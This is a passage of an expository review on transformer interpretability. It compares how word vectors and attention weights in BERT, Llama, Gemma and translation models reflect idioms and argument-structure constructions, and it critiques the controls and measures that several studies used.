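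A comparison of vectors and attention at one layer can come out in four ways:

| Word's vectors | Attention | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differs | The two contexts affect the word differently, and attention may be part of the cause. Differences in grammar or earlier layers could also produce both results. |
| Differ | Same | The same weights bring in different content, or the difference comes from an earlier layer or the feed-forward step. |
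| Same | Differs | The changed weights fall on tokens that contribute little, or their effects cancel. With incoming attention, the effect may be on other words. |
| Same | Same | These measures show no effect, though the cosine or an average over heads could hide a small one. |

Tian and colleagues' results for the key word belong in the first row at every layer. That row shows only that the two differences occur together, though it is the most encouraging row for a researcher who expects attention to explain the vectors.

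The second row is easy to misread as a contradiction. "Don't beat around the bush" and "Don't walk around the bush" match token by token except for the verb. Let aⱼ be the weight that "bush" gives to token j in the idiom, and vⱼ that token's value vector. Let bⱼ and wⱼ be the corresponding weight and value vector in the literal sentence. The outputs of one head for "bush" then differ by

Σ aⱼvⱼ − Σ bⱼwⱼ = Σ aⱼ(vⱼ − wⱼ) + Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)wⱼ.

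The first sum on the right is the effect of different content, and the second is the effect of different weights. If the weights are identical, the second sum is zero, but the outputs can still differ because of the first sum, as when "thorny" replaced "dry" in "dry bush burned". An attention plot would not show this difference. When both weights and content change, the size of each sum depends on which sentence's weights multiply the difference in content, so a researcher should compute the sums both ways.

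### Blocking attention in translation models

A researcher can test whether a difference in attention matters by blocking the attention and measuring what changes. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) did this in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* with models that translate English into seven European languages. The models' encoders have six layers and, like BERT, let each word draw on the words on both sides.

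Dankers and colleagues used about 37,000 sentences with 1,482 idioms. Their data had a better literal control than the sentences of Tian and colleagues, because the same phrases appeared both figuratively and literally. "At sea" is figurative in "in culinary school, I felt at sea" and literal in "the sailors were at sea". Dankers and colleagues also sorted the translations into word-for-word versions and paraphrases. The models paraphrased only 18% to 24% of the figurative uses, depending on the language.

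When an idiom was used figuratively, its words attended more to each other and less to the context. Attention from the context to the idiom was only slightly lower. These patterns were stronger when the model went on to paraphrase the idiom. They also held in about 7,000 sentences with phrases of equal length, so length is unlikely to explain them in these models.

Dankers and colleagues then chose one noun at a time and stopped all other tokens from attending to it in a single layer, leaving the layers below unchanged. To measure how much the other tokens' vectors changed in that layer, they used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear transformations that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The table compares figurative uses with literal ones.

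| Blocked noun | Vectors measured | Effect in figurative uses |
|---|---|---|
| In the idiom | Other words of the idiom | Larger |
| In the context | Words of the idiom | Smaller |
| In the idiom | Words of the context | Larger or smaller, depending on the layer |
| In the context | Other words of the context | About the same |

The first two results, that idiom words interact more with each other and take less from their context, match the attention weights. The third does not. Attention from the context to the idiom was slightly lower, but the idiom didn't reliably have less influence on the context. This direction is the closest to the one Tian and colleagues measured, so the drop in attention they found may be a poor measure of how much a word inside an idiom affects the rest of the sentence.

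Blocking attention to the noun increases attention to the remaining tokens, because the weights must still sum to 1. The measured change therefore reflects both the loss of the noun's contribution and the extra weight on the other tokens. Blocking attention in a single layer also doesn't remove what the noun contributed in earlier layers.

In another experiment, Dankers and colleagues changed the vectors and measured the effect on attention. They used amnesic probing to remove the information that separates idioms the model would paraphrase from idioms it would translate word for word. On average, 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrased translations became word-for-word, depending on the language. In the Dutch model, attention within the idiom fell and interaction with the context rose.

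Tian and colleagues had the reverse order in mind, with different attention producing different vectors. Both can be true, so a match between the two measures at one layer can't show which difference came first.

The experiment is weaker evidence about figurative meaning itself. As a control, Dankers and colleagues removed information about how common an idiom's words were, which changed 27% to 34% of the translations. In German and Swedish, the control changed as many translations as the main experiment. Paraphrased translations seem fragile in general, and the models often switch to a literal translation when something disturbs the vectors.

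### How early models recognise an idiom

Studies that intervene in language models mostly find that idiom processing starts in the lower layers. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and GPT-2 on 814 idioms, such as "think outside the box", with the last word removed. BERT-base supplied the right word for 28% of them and BERT-large for 37%.

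Haviv and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to the vectors at every layer to see how the prediction formed. For idioms that a model completed correctly, the lower layers moved the right word towards the top of the candidate list while its probability stayed close to zero. The upper layers then raised its probability to more than 0.6 on average. The prediction can therefore appear to form early or late in the same set of vectors, depending on whether the researcher plots the word's rank or its probability.

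A similar split could explain the growing gap that Tian and colleagues found. BERT would recognise the idiom in early layers, and the vectors would move further apart in later ones. The comparison is loose, because Haviv and colleagues had BERT predict a masked word, while Tian and colleagues left the word visible. The low completion rate also suggests that BERT-base may not have memorised many of the 838 idioms. If the gap comes from memorised idioms, it should be larger for those that BERT can complete.

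Haviv and colleagues tested the role of the layers in GPT-2 medium, which has 24, by setting most of the feed-forward output to zero in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. The share of idioms whose predicted word changed fell steeply as this intervention moved up through the first ten layers, and intervening in the upper layers rarely changed the prediction. Attention maps would not show this part of the process because it takes place in the feed-forward steps.

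Oh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-war between idioms’ figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, separated the two kinds of step. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, and used 245 idioms that also make sense literally. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words like "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one. Oh and colleagues added up the probabilities of 20 such words for each reading.

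They then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward step, at the idiom's tokens only, with its average over all the idiom sentences. In layers 0 to 3, both kinds of replacement made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely. Replacing attention had the largest effect in layer 1, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. From layer 4 on, replacing either step had little effect. The early layers also mattered most in the three other models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters.

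A test in the other direction supports this. Oh and colleagues copied activity from the early feed-forward steps and 20 selected attention heads into literal paraphrases such as "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying from random components changed both scores by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

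When a preceding sentence favoured one reading, it affected the idiom's tokens at slightly higher layers, mainly 2 to 6. The word after the idiom, "because", then carried mostly the figurative reading in layers 4 to 10, while a more direct route from the idiom to the final prediction carried mostly the literal one. The lack of an effect at the idiom's own tokens after layer 4 therefore doesn't mean that later layers have no role, since information from those tokens may already have passed to later words by then.

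Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, looked for the attention links behind eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The method compares "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" and with near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "That was easy", while the near-copies stayed below about 0.45. The near-copies keep the grammar and most of the words, so they isolate the idiom better than an unrelated literal sentence would.

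Gomes then replaced individual attention links with those from a near-copy and recorded which replacements changed the similarity to the plain meaning. The important links between words were mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning formed in layers 3 to 5. One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, including "under the weather", where replacing that head's links changed the cosine by as much as 0.14.

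Gomes also found that early processing changed which idiom words later heads attended to, so here too the vectors shaped the attention. But the search for links stopped at layer 4 or 5, where the idiom had pulled ahead of the near-copies, so it couldn't find any role for higher layers. Gemma and Llama process text from left to right, so the last word of an idiom is the first that can draw on the whole phrase. In BERT, every word of the idiom can do so from the first layer, and the processing may be spread differently.

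The layers that retrieve the figurative meaning in Llama and Gemma correspond, by relative depth, to about the first three layers of BERT-base. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) reviewed work on idioms, compounds and similar phrases in BERT-like models and found that lower layers usually performed best. In one study it cites, a classifier's ability to tell idiomatic from literal uses levelled off around layer 4 and generally peaked in the middle layers. Some other studies got their best results from higher layers.

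These results are consistent with the growing gap in BERT's word vectors, because a difference that enters at layer 3 can keep widening through layer 12. But they weaken the inference that BERT computes an idiom's meaning in its deeper layers. To test that directly, a researcher could stop "bush" from attending to "beat" in layers 1 to 3 of BERT-base, then separately in layers 8 to 10, and compare how much each change reduces the gap at layer 12.

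## Cases where vectors and attention disagree

Tian and colleagues found that a word's vectors and the attention it receives both change inside an idiom. Liu and Wu report that the two measures give different results for constructions, which are sentence patterns with a meaning of their own. In BERT-base, the vector of a sentence's subject indicates which construction the sentence uses, but the attention the subject receives hardly does.

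### Four constructions, three measures

| Construction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultative | An action changes the state of something | "She painted the wall red" |
| Caused-motion | Someone makes something move along a path | "He pushed the cart into the garage" |
| Ditransitive | Someone transfers something to a recipient | "She gave him a book" |
| Way | Someone makes progress by means of an action | "He fought his way to the top" |

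Liu and Wu collected 200 sentences of each type, half from the British National Corpus and half from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. They used only fiction so that genre differences would not affect the results. They searched for part-of-speech sequences, checked the sentences by hand, and labelled the subject, verb and object in each. Then they applied three measures to the same runs of BERT-base.

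The Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV) measures how well groups of vectors separate, where 0 means no separation and −1 means very strong separation. For the [CLS] vectors, separation was strongest at layer 4, with a GDV of about −0.072, then weakened slightly and levelled off.

Linear probes then classified the construction from a single token's vector, with chance accuracy at 25%. Their accuracy was at or near chance at layer 1 but exceeded 90% from layer 2 to layer 12 for every token type tested: [CLS], subject, verb, object and determiner.

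These two results already seem to conflict. A GDV of −0.072 is weaker than the −0.14 that Schilling and colleagues got for two wide, overlapping clouds of points, yet the probes were nearly always right. This is probably because the GDV weights all 768 coordinates equally, while a probe can rely on a few. If one coordinate separates two equal groups perfectly and the other 767 are noise, a probe that uses this coordinate makes no mistakes, but the GDV is only about −0.001.

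The third measure was incoming attention, summed for each word in each head. Liu and Wu compared these sums between constructions using the Fisher Discriminant Ratio (FDR):

FDR = (mean of a − mean of b)² / (variance of a + variance of b),

where a and b are two constructions. Suppose that in one head, objects receive an average of 1.4 in ditransitives and 1.0 in resultatives, with a variance of 0.04 in each. The FDR is 0.4² / 0.08 = 2. If subjects receive 0.90 and 0.85 with the same variances, their FDR is 0.05² / 0.08, or about 0.03.

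Objects had the highest FDR in almost all layers, peaking in layers 4 to 7. Verbs came second and followed a similar curve, while subjects and [CLS] stayed low throughout.

### Two explanations for the subject

Liu and Wu call this a dissociation. They think BERT tells constructions apart by specialising its attention in the verb and its object, and that the distinction can then be read from every word's vector.

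A simpler explanation is that attention to the subject doesn't determine the subject's own vector. If "he" gives the same weight to the word after the verb in every sentence, it still takes in different information from "his" in "He fought his way to the top" than from "the" in "He pushed the cart into the garage". The subject's vector can therefore reveal the construction even if attention to the subject never changes.

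Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, also found that BERT readily spreads information in this way. They probed each word's vector in sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge" for facts about the other words. In BERT's last layer, the subject's vector contained information about whether the object was plural or animate, and whether the verb was of the type that allows both "the warden melted the ice" and "the ice melted". A probe could use such facts about the verb and object to identify many constructions from the subject's vector, even if the vector doesn't represent any construction as such.

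Attention weights may not need to vary with the sentence. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention matrix over many texts and made BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa use this average for every input. They then trained classifiers on the vectors for six tasks. Replacing all the matrices lowered performance by only 8% on average. The table shows three of the tasks for RoBERTa-base. The last column gives the results when each token attended only to itself.

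| Task | Original attention | Average attention | Attention to itself only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

With average attention, two sentences of the same length have identical attention weights, so an FDR analysis would find nothing to separate their constructions. The vectors still take in context, as the gap between the last two columns shows. But performance dropped sharply on judging whether a sentence is acceptable. This is probably the closest of these tasks to recognising constructions, so some grammatical information seems to depend on attention that adapts to the sentence.

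Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found a similar division in models that read from left to right. They trained one model with its mixing weights fixed at random values. It classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative slightly better than a standard model (92.56% against 90.55%). When it had to look up the value paired with a given key earlier in the input, it scored 11.24%, against the standard model's 100%. Fixed weights can therefore be enough when a task depends on which words are present, but not when the model has to find one particular item.

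### An uneven comparison

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the FDR is a much harder test than the probe. The probe learns from labelled examples how to weight and combine 768 numbers, whereas the FDR is calculated separately for each head from a single number.

In the made-up example, the subject's FDR was 0.03. If the values follow a bell curve, the best cut-off for one head would distinguish the two constructions correctly only 55% of the time. Combining 12 independent heads with the same small difference would raise this to 67%, and combining 144 would raise it to 93%. Real heads carry overlapping information, so the true figures would be lower, but a low FDR in every head doesn't show that attention to the subject lacks the information. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe on the attention weights as on the word vectors.

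The high FDR for objects may come from the words around them rather than from specialisation. The four patterns differ mainly in what follows the verb. The object of a ditransitive comes after another noun or pronoun, and the object of a caused-motion sentence comes before a preposition. The subject usually has the same surroundings in all four. Many heads attend to neighbouring words, so attention to the object would vary more across the patterns than attention to the subject, even if BERT were not specialised for verbs and objects.

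Averaging FDR across pairs of constructions can also mislead. Four constructions make six pairs, and three of these include the Way construction, whose object is always the same word. If those three pairs had an FDR of 1.0 and the others had 0.1, the average would be 0.55, which would wrongly suggest that the head can separate constructions in general.

### Missing controls

The word "way" could also help the probes. A probe that recognised only this word would get all 200 Way sentences right and, by guessing, a third of the other 600, for an accuracy of 50%, twice the chance level. Liu and Wu treat the tight, isolated cluster of Way sentences as evidence for an abstract pattern, but a shared word would also produce such a cluster.

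The search patterns supplied cues for the other constructions. In the American corpus, the pattern for ditransitives required a pronoun straight after the verb, the one for resultatives ended in an adjective, and the one for caused-motion sentences ended in a preposition. Such cues are part of what defines a construction, so a probe can legitimately use them, but it then needs nothing more abstract than the order of a few parts of speech.

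*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter design, which Li and colleagues applied to RoBERTa and a smaller related model in 2022. Their test sentences shared no words, so a model could not group them by vocabulary. In a second experiment, they put random verbs into each construction and measured whether the verb's vector moved closer to that of a verb typical of the construction.

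A researcher can't remove "way" from the Way construction but could add other sentences that contain the word. "He lost his way" matches the search pattern of a verb, a possessive and "way", but it doesn't mean that he made progress by losing something. If the probe labels such sentences as Way constructions, it has learned the word rather than the construction.

Liu and Wu also didn't test a randomised network, which matters particularly for the early layers, where their probes first succeed. Wu and colleagues compared trained and random versions of two other transformers, GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that the lowest layers of the trained models resembled many layers of the random ones. If BERT is similar, comparing against a random network is more important for a high score at layer 2 than for one at layer 8.

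### The same analysis on generated sentences

*Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT* (Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) reports a very similar analysis of 2,000 sentences generated by GPT-4, 500 for each of four constructions. Three of the constructions were the same as in the later study, but the fourth was the plain transitive ("The cat chased the mouse") instead of the Way construction. The paper first appeared in 2024.

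| Measure | Liu and Wu | Ramezani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best separation of [CLS] vectors | Layer 4 | Layer 2 |
| Separation in later layers | Slightly weaker, then level | Weaker in layers 5–7, slightly better in 8–12 |
| Most distinctive incoming attention | Object, then verb | Object, then verb, then determiner |
| Subject and [CLS] in attention | Low | Low |
| Depth of the attention effect | Strongest in layers 4–7 | Similar across layers |

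Both studies found the clearest separation of [CLS] vectors in the lowest third of the network, and both rank the object first in attention. The same ranking appears without the Way construction, so the word "way" can't be the whole explanation for the object's high FDR. The studies differ on the middle layers. Liu and Wu call layers 4 to 7 crucial for constructions, partly because they found that attention peaks there, but Ramezani and colleagues found no clear attention peak, and their [CLS] vectors separated less well in layers 5 to 7.

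Ramezani and colleagues also computed the GDV for individual words. Separation stayed moderate for subjects and determiners, rose steadily from layer 1 to layer 12 for verbs, and peaked at layer 10 for objects. Constructions would therefore appear best separated near the bottom of BERT in a study of [CLS] alone, but near the top in a study of objects.

The measures also disagree for the object. Incoming attention to it already distinguished the constructions in the early layers, but its own vectors didn't separate well until after layer 5. For the subject, the vectors distinguished the constructions, but incoming attention didn't distinguish them well. Both results make sense if incoming attention mostly reflects a word's effect on other words.

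The generated sentences differ in length between constructions. Counting [CLS] and [SEP], the templates have 7 tokens for transitives and ditransitives, 9 for resultatives and 10 for caused-motion sentences. The object is the last word in the short sentences and comes before a preposition in the long ones, which could affect the attention it receives. Ramezani and colleagues report that separation became much worse when they randomised the sentence structure within each construction, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the clusters. But they describe BERT as fine-tuned on these sentences in one place and as used without fine-tuning in another, and fine-tuning could have created some of the separation.

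### The jump at layer 2

The rise in the [CLS] probe's score from chance at layer 1 to more than 90% at layer 2 is hard to believe as Liu and Wu describe it. Before the first layer, [CLS] has the same vector in every sentence, so the probe has to score at chance. After one layer, attention has already added information from all the words to that vector, and there is no obvious reason why the probe should still score at chance.

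The score for objects is stranger. Liu and Wu call "way" the object of the Way construction, so a probe on the object's vector should recognise these sentences and score about 50% at any layer, including the input.

A mistake in numbering the layers could explain part of this. Ramezani and colleagues describe a similar jump twice, one layer apart. In the abstract, accuracy is at chance at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 on, but in the caption of the probe results figure, it is at chance at layer 0 (the input vectors) and above 90% from layer 1 on. At layer 0, only [CLS] and determiners are at chance, since subjects, verbs and objects already carry some information about the construction.

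The caption is more consistent with how BERT works. If Liu and Wu's "layer 1" is also the input, the chance-level score for [CLS] is expected, and one layer of attention is enough to make the construction readable. Their chance-level scores for verbs and objects would still need another explanation. Relabelling the curve would also weaken their claim that the earliest layers lack information about constructions.

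### Comparing whole models

Vectors and attention can also give different pictures when researchers compare entire models. In 2020, Wu and colleagues ran several language models on the same newspaper text and measured how similar their layers were. They compared vectors in two ways. One looks for the single coordinate in another layer that correlates best with a given coordinate. The other, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole layers:

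CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|).

X and Y hold the two layers' vectors, one row per word, with each column's average subtracted. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

CKA and correlations between single coordinates can disagree about how similar two layers are. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, p and q, with equal variance, and another has (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. The second layer is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, so CKA gives its maximum of 1. But the highest correlation between a coordinate in one layer and a coordinate in the other is only 0.71.

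Wu and colleagues made parallel comparisons for attention, matching each head with its most similar head in another layer and also comparing all the heads of a layer at once. For BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, the results diverged in several ways:

- Across different models, whole layers of vectors were fairly similar but single coordinates were not. For attention it was the other way round, since single heads often had a close match in another model but the full sets of heads differed.
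- The similarity between neighbouring layers, which was clear in the vectors, was often hard to see in attention because all the layers of a model resembled one another.
- Attention in every layer of GPT-2 resembled attention in the bottom layers of BERT-large. The vectors did not single out those layers in this way.

The residual connection probably explains the result for neighbouring layers, since it carries over much of each vector but none of the attention weights.

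Wu and colleagues still thought the two kinds of comparison mostly agreed. In both, models of the same family were more alike, and the lower layers of XLNet matched higher layers of BERT. The researchers also found attention harder to interpret because its finer patterns were less visible. So two models can look alike overall in both vectors and attention even if they don't use matching layers in the same way.

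### Learning from a disagreement

When vectors and attention change together, as in the idiom study, the cause remains unclear. When they disagree, we can sometimes rule out one possible cause. If the construction can be identified from the subject's vector while attention to the subject really stays the same, then a change in that attention can't have put the information in the vector.

The next step would be to check whether the subject's outgoing attention differs between constructions.

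*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) offers a more direct test called Value Zeroing, which removes one token's value vector and measures how much another token's vector changes. Its scores correlated highly with probing accuracy across layers, unlike those of earlier methods. Applied to "He fought his way to the top", the test would show at which layer "way" affects the vector for "he".

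Hassid and colleagues' average attention matrices could help decide between the two explanations for the subject. A researcher could use them to give BERT the same attention weights for all four constructions, with sentences of equal length, and then train a new probe on the subject's vector. If Liu and Wu are right that BERT relies on specialised attention to the verb and object, the probe's accuracy should fall sharply. If accuracy stays near 90%, the construction can be read from the subject's vector without the attention differences they measured.
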